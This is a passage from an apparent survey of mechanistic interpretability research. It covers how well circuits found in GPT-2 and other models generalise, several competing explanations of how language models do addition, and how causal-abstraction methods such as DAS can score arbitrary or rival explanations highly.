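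Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" added 10 connections to the original 110, and a third mention required another 10. With these additions, the circuit does worse at the task but explains the model better, with a faithfulness of 0.77 for two mentions and 0.79 for three. The researchers searched the other heads and found none that needed adding, so all three circuits contain the same 26 heads.

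### The same heads without the same algorithm

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of the heads, but the three-step algorithm doesn't generalise. On the new prompts, GPT-2 must have some way of choosing between two repeated names, and the algorithm doesn't include one.

An algorithm that avoids whichever name was mentioned last would also give the right answer to every prompt in the table. On the original prompts, the last name mentioned is always the repeated one, so the answers can't distinguish the two algorithms. Avoiding the last name mentioned can't be the whole procedure either, because GPT-2's score depends on how often the prompt mentions Mary. The model may use both cues.

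Nainani and colleagues looked for the point in GPT-2 where one name becomes favored over the other. They found that GPT-2 does better when the indirect object is the first name in the prompt, and that head 2.2 (head 2 in layer 2) mostly attends to whichever name comes first. It is not clear how the second finding would explain the first. Head 2.2 supplies information to the heads that detect repetition, so if the circuit works as described, more attention to the indirect object should make GPT-2 suppress that name more, and putting it first should lower the score. Nainani and colleagues leave the details to later work.

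Researchers could record the output of the S-Inhibition Heads on an original prompt and swap it into a prompt where both names are repeated. If the logit difference returned to about 3.5, the heads would probably represent the name to avoid in the same way in both cases, with a weaker signal when both names are repeated. Nainani and colleagues compared the heads' attention to each token, which doesn't establish what information the heads pass on.

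### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit can also fail on prompts of exactly the kind that researchers used to find it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in three published circuits. They compared the full model's probabilities M(t) for the next token with the circuit's probabilities C(t), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

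$$D(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the model and the circuit give identical probabilities. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55 percent, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean a probability of 0.6 percent.

They gave the components outside the circuit the states those components take on one other prompt, called the replacement, instead of average states. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacements, making a million pairs. The replacement could mention a different place and object as well as different names. In a second test, they matched the pairs as the original datasets had, so both prompts in an indirect-object pair had the same place and object. They also tested a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year and one that predicts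 the next parameter in a Python function's description.

| Circuit | Mean, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs | Mean, mixed pairs | Worst, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

For indirect objects, the worst matched pair is more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The circuit for years has no comparable failures. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, its most likely answer is the same as the model's.

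In the worst mixed pair, the prompt is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them", which would be a sensible completion of the replacement prompt, in which Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. The components outside the circuit can therefore determine the answer, although the task shouldn't depend on them if the circuit is right.

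This doesn't contradict the original 87 percent, because the two scores measure different things. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit that ranks "them" first can still score well if it puts Tiffany far enough above Sean. But in the ten worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model's first choice is always the indirect object and the circuit's is always the subject, which would count against the circuit on either score.

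Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many bad cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and they speculate that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. When they grouped the results by object, the circuit did especially badly on both, which gives the idea some support. But the dataset has only eight objects, and four of the ten worst mixed pairs involve a basketball. The object in the prompt clearly affects how well the circuit works, but romance may not be the reason.

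### Circuits that differ within one task

Nainani and colleagues found the same heads on every kind of prompt they tried. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made a broader comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* and found less agreement. They made variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two or letters instead of names. In GPT-2 small and two larger models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

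For indirect objects, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 3 of 21 pairs of variants. Only one did in 14 pairs, and neither did in 4. Across all four tasks, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. The pairs in which neither transferred are the best evidence for different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain the components needed for the other variant's prompts, plus some others.

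The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to which would transfer. The median overlap, measured as the fraction of connections in either circuit that were in both, was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

A single circuit can also hide a difference between mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than knocking out every component. Yet a single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, about as well as separate circuits did. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore no evidence that a network processes all the examples in the same way.

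They propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter most for each one before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two variants, and in four the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random grouping gave a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to detect only large differences.

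Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. They followed the signals that determine where each head attends back through the earlier components. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect objects fell into groups that depended heavily on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads in different groups received different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. Across four languages, the models used many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language, so a list of heads would not show these differences in signals.

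Circuits with different connections can also do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads "A B C D", later reads "A B C", and should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but they worked on each other's inputs, and tests that swapped internal states between the two kinds of input succeeded. Repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency also returned different connections, so the search apparently picks one of many sets of connections that would work.

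Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow either of two rules depending on a cue. In these networks, the circuits differed both in their connections and in what they could do. They also found that a common scoring method raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. This method keeps every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, not only the connections that the search selected.

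Transfer tests are more informative than comparing lists of components, but they measure only whether a circuit produces the right output. The original indirect-object circuit would pass a transfer test on prompts with both names repeated if it were scored only on getting the right answer, even though it reaches that answer differently from the full model.

### Guarantees over a set of inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated that, with a random sample of 1,049 independent prompt pairs, one can be 95 percent confident that the true 99th percentile of the divergence is no higher than the sample's 99.5th percentile. This bound doesn't cover the remaining 1 percent of pairs, for which the divergence could be arbitrarily large.

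Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They choose a set Z of inputs, usually all those within a small distance of some examples, and require that

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z$$

where f_G is the output of the full network, f_C is the output of the circuit with everything else held at fixed values, and δ is the largest difference they will accept. They place a copy of the circuit next to the network, feed both the same input, and use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. A second version keeps the input fixed and lets the components outside the circuit take any state that an input in Z can produce. A guarantee of that second kind would exclude failures like the one with Tiffany and Sean, for the replacements it covers.

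Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on image models, where a small change to an input gives another possible input. They found that extremely small changes could stop a circuit found by ordinary sampling from matching the network. A name in a sentence can't change by a small amount, so for indirect objects a more natural set of inputs would be a finite list of prompts. If the list were short enough, researchers could check every prompt.

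The guarantee applies only to one particular circuit, and a slightly different dataset might lead to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this separate problem by certifying that the circuit stays the same when the dataset changes within a stated limit.

Even if a circuit matches a network's output on every input, that doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six components and outputs 1 if an odd number of those components are 1. The first component equals x₂, the second equals x₁, and the fourth is 1 when the inputs differ. The network always outputs x₂. The first component alone gives the same output, and so do the second and fourth together, because x₁ and whether the inputs differ determine x₂. Both circuits are correct on all four possible inputs, but they share no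 components, and only the two-component circuit uses x₁.

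## Addition in large language models: partial explanations that add up or conflict

Hadad and colleagues showed in a toy network that two circuits can both match the network's output without sharing any components. A similar problem arises with ordinary addition in large language models, which learned to complete prompts such as "23+42=" from general text. Several groups have studied how they add, sometimes using the same models, and their explanations sound incompatible. Each explanation leaves some behaviour out, so they could be parts of one account or competing accounts.

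### Thousands of neurons with small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The problems used numbers from 0 to 300 and had single-token answers. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token. From layer 16 on, the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, write the answer there. For addition, a circuit of six attention heads and all the MLP layers had a faithfulness of 0.97.

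The units of an MLP layer are called neurons. The 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5 percent of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nikankin and colleagues tested each of these neurons against a set of simple rules, which they call heuristics, and sorted the neurons by rule. A neuron might respond when the first number is even, when the answer lies between 150 and 180, or when a number has particular digits.

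1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. If the rule concerns the answer, multiply each activation by how strongly the neuron's output promotes the right answer.
3. Count the pairs of numbers that satisfy the rule, and call this count k.
4. Take the k pairs with the highest values. If at least 60 percent of them satisfy the rule, give the neuron that label.

This gave at least one label to 91 percent of the neurons. The threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all pairs have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would reach about 50 percent on that rule, but only about 10 percent on a rule about one particular last digit.

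Nikankin and colleagues then set all neurons with a given label to zero. Accuracy started at 95 percent and fell by 29 points on average, with a larger drop on prompts that satisfy the rule than on others. In another experiment, they chose a prompt and removed neurons whose rules apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

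They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many independent rules each slightly raise the scores of some answers. The ablations are good evidence that the labels predict which prompts a neuron matters for, but weaker evidence that the neurons work independently, since removing neurons that jointly build one representation of the sum would also reduce accuracy.

The account also does little to explain errors. On average, prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, and the neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit only on prompts that the models answer correctly, and GPT-J gets just 23 percent of the additions right.

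### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the vector for a number a is roughly

$$h(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\right]$$

where C is a matrix that they fit by linear regression. Each period T places the number on a circle. With T = 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point, and with T = 2, the circle separates odd from even. The term a grows steadily, which stretches the circles into a helix.

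To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector of the first number in a prompt. For example, they might run "71+42=" with the vector for 71 replaced by the formula's value for 23, and measure how much this raises the logit of 65, the score that the network converts into a probability. This test is more demanding than an ordinary swap because the inserted vector comes from a formula, not from another run.

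| What replaces the vector in GPT-J | Average rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The recorded vector | 8.34 |
| The helix, with nine terms | 7.21 |
| The nine main directions of variation in the data | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86 percent of the full effect. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no relevant effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

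The vector at the last token looks like a helix for the sum. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to that token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm because it adds angles. For example, on the circle with period 10, 23 is at 108 degrees and 42 is at 72 degrees. They add up to 180 degrees, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 65.

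The helix helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent are 10 too low and 27.9 percent are 10 too high. Suppose the correct answer is 65, and each candidate answer n gets a score of cos(2π(n − 65)/T), added over the four circles with equal weight. Then 65 scores 4 and 64 and 66 score about 1.1, but 55 and 75 score 3.8 because they match 65 on three circles and nearly match it on the fourth. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failures to carry cause these errors.

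Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP layers combine the angles. GPT-J still gets 80 percent of prompts right when all but about 1 percent of its neurons are held at their averages. Replacing the inputs of that 1 percent with a fitted formula based on the helix keeps roughly three quarters of that performance, which would mean about 60 percent of prompts answered correctly. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

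### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced addition in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other determines its last digit from memorised sums of digits. For 23 + 42, an estimate in the mid-sixties and a last digit of 5 give 65. The researchers traced individual prompts, and their method can miss computations, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's addition the two paths explain.

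*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar division, with long periods for approximate size and short periods for remainders, such as whether a number is odd or even. It assigns the first job mainly to MLP layers and the second mainly to attention layers. But Kantamneni and Tegmark find that GPT-J's MLP layers drive the computation, including the short periods, while its attention heads mostly move information. Differences in training may explain some of this disagreement. According to *Close enough?* (2026), the first paper studied GPT-2-XL after further training on arithmetic, as well as GPT-J and another model without that training. *Close enough?* also reports Baeumel and colleagues' finding that models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, which would divide the task by digit instead.

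### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the neurons to the circles. They studied Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a subspace at the last token that holds the answer just after layer 18, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 1.00.

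They then found that 28 of the neurons in that layer's MLP, or 0.2 percent, write mainly into this subspace. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this layer's contribution to addition, although both tests left every other layer intact.

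The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on a circle of that period. Two neurons have period 2, and removing both on questions about months moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

A neuron can thus follow a simple rule and also be part of a helix. Suppose its activation is cos(2π(a − 6)/10), where a is the first number. Its activation is highest exactly when a ends in 6, so Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would label it "first number ends in 6" with a perfect match. Its weaker responses distinguish it from a neuron that detects only that digit. A digit detector would respond equally weakly to 17 and 11, whereas this neuron's activation is 0.81 for 17 and −1 for 11.

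| Account | Inputs covered | Parts of the network | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Correctly answered problems with numbers from 0 to 300 | 200 neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama3-8B | 9 percent of those neurons, and most of what separates right from wrong answers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | Vectors for the numbers and the sum, and GPT-J's heads and MLP layers | How the angles combine, and 14 percent of the first number's effect |
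| Anthropic's researchers | Individual sums | Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Any computation that the tracing misses |
| Feucht and colleagues | Sums of numbers from 1 to 100, and questions about months, weekdays and hours | 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B | Some sums of large numbers, and the step from a sum to a month |

### A swap that could separate them

These accounts are largely compatible. Many of the rule-following neurons could be reading and writing the helix, and Claude's two paths resemble the long and short periods. Nikankin and colleagues call the work on periodic features a partial view, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods.

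The accounts differ on whether the answer passes through a shared representation of the sum. In the Clock account, the later layers of GPT-J read the sum from the helix for the sum. If the rules in the bag of heuristics are independent, many late neurons should respond to the two numbers being added, whatever that helix contains.

A swap in GPT-J could test this, with 23 + 42 = 65 as the base and 9 + 18 = 27 as the source. After layer 18, the swap would replace the part of the sum's helix with periods 2, 5 and 10 and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. The Clock account and an account with separate paths for size and last digit both predict 67, the number closest to 65 that ends in 7. Late neurons that respond to 23 and 42 would still support 65. An answer of 27 would mean that the swapped part carried the whole sum, and an answer of 57 would miss 67 by 10, a familiar error. If both kinds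 of process contribute, 65 and 67 should both have high scores.

Results from Llama-3.1-8B give some support to each side. When Feucht and colleagues swapped the answer subspace after layer 18, the model nearly always gave the source's answer, although information about the base's numbers could remain elsewhere in the vector. This favours a shared sum, but DAS had trained the subspace to have this effect. They also tried to change the sum by moving its position on the circles directly, using a scaling factor of 10. They take the use of this factor as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override later computation, which leaves room for other contributions.

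A result in one model may not carry over to another. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. In its models trained from scratch on addition, with each number as a single token, several strategies were possible, and the representations depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a version of Llama-3.2-1B further trained on arithmetic, probes at the answer position could read the last digit of each number but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Finding the two numbers on circles is therefore not evidence that the model adds them there.

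### The Clock and the Pizza

Smaller networks make it easier to see how several computations can contribute to the same answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 59. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on circles, with a at angle wa. Each circle has its own step w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

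The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and works out the answer from its direction. The algorithms give a candidate answer c different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

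Zhong and colleagues could therefore distinguish the algorithms by whether the right answer's score depends on a − b. It did in a network with constant attention, but showed no such dependence in a network with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. As they increased the strength of attention, networks changed sharply from Pizza to Clock.

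Within a single network, Zhong and colleagues found several copies of the Pizza algorithm working in parallel, each on its own circle. One circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy, and three gave 91.4 percent. Combining them improves accuracy because each copy is weak for different inputs. For example, when the two numbers differ by 26, the Pizza factors on the three main circles are 0.03 (k = 17), 0.53 (k = 3) and 0.34 (k = 44). Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks may also use the Clock algorithm on some circles and the Pizza algorithm on others, but they did not demonstrate this.

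Later researchers dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues group all the neurons in each representation, compare hundreds of circuits, and conclude that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention use the same algorithm and equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) interprets both as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders, but acknowledges that they differ at a lower level.

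Part of this dispute depends on the choice of variables. A high-level model with one variable per circle, holding the position of a + b, could describe both kinds of network. A model that also predicts how the scores change with a − b has to distinguish between them. Two explanations can therefore conflict in their details and still be consistent with the same simpler model.

### Four ways to join partial explanations

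| Way of joining | What it claims | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | One explanation applies to each input | A rule predicts which one, and swaps across the boundary give the predicted results |
| Sum | Every part contributes to every answer with fixed strength | Removing two parts changes each score by the total of their separate effects |
| Weighted mixture | The strength of each part depends on the input | Weights set on some inputs predict the scores on others, even when the parts favour different answers |
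| Refinement | The partial explanations follow from one model with more variables | Swaps of several variables at once pass, including where a simpler model fails |

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so it might switch to a different way of adding at 100. To establish this, researchers would need to measure how well each explanation scores on the other's inputs, and predict what happens when activations are swapped between two-digit and three-digit problems. The combined models for GPT-2 small lacked both the scores and the prediction.

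A sum makes a claim about how the parts combine. Let Δ_A(c) be the change in the score of answer c when one removes part A, and define the others in the same way. Then

$$\Delta_{AB}(c)=\Delta_A(c)+\Delta_B(c)$$

has to hold for every candidate answer. Accuracy is the wrong measure for this test, because it changes only when another answer overtakes the right one. Removing one group of neurons can have no effect on accuracy, and removing two can ruin it, even if their contributions to the scores add up exactly. A network in which other components take over after a removal, as GPT-2 small's attention heads did in the indirect-object task, fails the test.

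The Clock formula describes a sum when a network uses several circles, each with a fixed strength. The Pizza formula describes a weighted mixture, because a circle's strength depends on a − b. The geometry determines these weights, so they don't have to be fitted separately for each pair of numbers. The mixture for entity retrieval has fitted weights, so it needs more testing on new inputs. In both cases, a mixture is needed only if its variable weights predict individual swaps better than fixed weights do.

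When a causal model fails, researchers can refine it by adding a variable, as Li and colleagues did when they split a logical formula into its parts. Feucht and colleagues give an example with addition questions about months. A simple model computes the answer directly from the starting month and the number of months added. Their refined model first computes an ordinary sum, so August plus six gives 14, and then converts 14 to February.

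The two models make different predictions for questions with the same answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a swap can transfer only "March" in the simple model, but it can transfer 3 or 15 in the refined model. Feucht and colleagues swapped the state after layer 18 from month questions into addition prompts, and the outputs distinguished such sums. The language model gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never gave a month. Even when it had answered the month question wrongly, the swap produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. The simple model could not have shown that the error in these cases came after the addition.

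### Why separate successes do not add up

Suppose that one research group has verified a variable for the last digit on 60 percent of inputs, and another has verified a variable for rough size on 60 percent. It doesn't follow that both hold on 60 percent. If p and q are the two shares, the overlap is at least

$$p+q-1$$

which here is only 20 percent. The overlap would be 36 percent if the two sets were independent, and 60 percent if they were the same set. Three variables verified on 60 percent each might have no inputs in common. For n variables to be sure of sharing any input, their average coverage must exceed (n − 1)/n, or 90 percent for ten variables. An overlap of 20 percent of the inputs also contains only 4 percent of the swaps.

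Even on the shared inputs, testing the two variables separately doesn't show that they can change together. For example, another network might add two numbers and round the total, but swapping either number might transfer only 90 percent of the difference between base and source. If the base is 20 + 30, changing the first number to 24 should give 54, and the network's total of 53.6 rounds to 54. Changing only the second number to 34 also gives 54, as predicted. Changing both should give 58, but the total is 57.2, which rounds to 57, so the joint swap fails even though each variable passes when tested alone.

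Testing the last digit and rough size together requires two source prompts. With 23 + 42 as the base, one could take the last digit from 9 + 18 = 27 and the rough size from 31 + 53 = 84. If the model holds the two variables separately and combines them as the explanation predicts, it should answer 87, which is not the sum in any of the three prompts.

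## Random networks and XOR: high scores for arbitrary or rival explanations

Researchers who test an explanation choose how to translate activations into high-level values, which rival explanations to try and, if they claim only partial success, which inputs to count. Enough freedom in any of these choices can give a wrong explanation a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

### Alignment maps that do the computation

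In distributed alignment search (DAS), the map from activations to coordinates is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

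1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

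Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice. They show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if activations have unlimited precision. They accept that the third can fail in some networks.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. For example, in the network that adds three numbers, the state identifies the input, so a map can put P = X + Y in one coordinate and a code for the whole input in the others. For the base (4, 2, 8), the coordinates hold 6 and the code for (4, 2, 8). Swapping in P from the source (3, 9, 7) gives 12 and the code for (4, 2, 8). No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused state, including one from which the later layers output 20.

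The network passes the test, but the map, not the network, computed 12 + 8. With a similar map, the same network would also pass as one that adds X and Z first. The theorem covers only swapped values that come from running inputs through the network, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, rotations gave the familiar pattern, with much lower IIA at the third layer for the models that compute equality relations. A ten-layer non-linear map gave those models near-perfect IIA at every layer. Conclusions about where the network merges the two relations therefore depend on the map. Even when the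 network's weights were random, the most complex map reached an IIA above 0.8.

The hypothesis that the network copies the first object scored about 0.5 with every map. A similar score in the original DAS study seemed to show that the network discards the objects. Further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network keeps the object's identity, but that their map was too small to use it.

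They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on identifying indirect objects. Their high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swapping its value should change who receives the object. With an eight-layer map, IIA was near-perfect for the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Untrained models of every size reached 100 percent IIA. Fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, scored somewhat lower.

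The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task. The map probably extracts the names and their order from the activations, then produces a state that makes the random later layers output the right name. The scores come from held-out prompts, so the map did more than memorise its training examples. But IIA was low when the test prompts used only names absent from training, perhaps because the map had learned which states produce each name in the training set.

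### Does restricting the map solve the problem?

Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, and suggest that generalisation to new data should play a larger part in causal abstraction. They don't think there is a principled way yet to choose how complex a map may be. A rotation could miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while a more flexible map could find one that the network doesn't use.

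One reply is that rotations have been enough so far. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there is no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This is some reason to start with linear maps, but it is weaker evidence that language models store everything linearly, since most searches could find only linear variables.

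Results from Pythia also favour linear maps. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, while the eight-layer map scored near 1 throughout. Still, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps, too, can partly learn the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, and adding a general linear step raised the risk of such false links.

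### Thousands of explanations for XOR

An explanation can also have too many rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to build XOR from simpler operations, using formulas up to three operations deep. Examples include "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". They tested two of the 56 by hand, trying different groups of neurons and different ways to translate their activations into true and false. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each of the two algorithms.

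A single alignment can't support every algorithm. If A is true and B is false in the base, and A is false and B is true in the source, swapping "A or B" should leave the answer true, but swapping "A and not B" should make it false. The two algorithms can both pass because each can use different neurons. There are also few tests, since XOR has four inputs and swapping one variable therefore gives only 16 combinations of base and source, apart from any noise added to the inputs.

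Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from circuits to interpretations. They ran every possible circuit in the network by itself and found 85 that gave all the right answers. They then looked for logical operations that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

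| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number found by starting with circuits | Median number found by starting with algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These figures leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four operations did not reduce it significantly further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

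Many of these explanations need not conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may store a variable twice or pass it from one layer to the next. Two circuits can also each be sufficient without either being a false description. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both had a perfect IIA, because a perfect score for one is then no evidence against the other.

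Méloux and colleagues argue that several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but that current criteria are not enough to identify the one algorithm it uses. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest requiring explanations to account for more of the network's states and to pass several kinds of test. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at that scale.

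### A direction that opens a dormant pathway

Swapping one learned direction gives researchers much less freedom than a ten-layer map does, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can still mislead.

Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden activations, (x, 0, x). Its output is the third activation plus twice the second, so it returns x. Only the third activation carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

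Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and we replace the base's value with the source's along the direction that combines the first two activations equally. The base state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the third activation hasn't changed. The swap uses the variation in the first activation to switch on the second activation, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

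Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the names, once inside the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. To check each direction, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and swapped activations along only the remaining part.

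The score is the percentage fall in GPT-2's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Above 100 percent, GPT-2 prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect of the swap.

| What the swap replaces | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
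| The whole main vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the main vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

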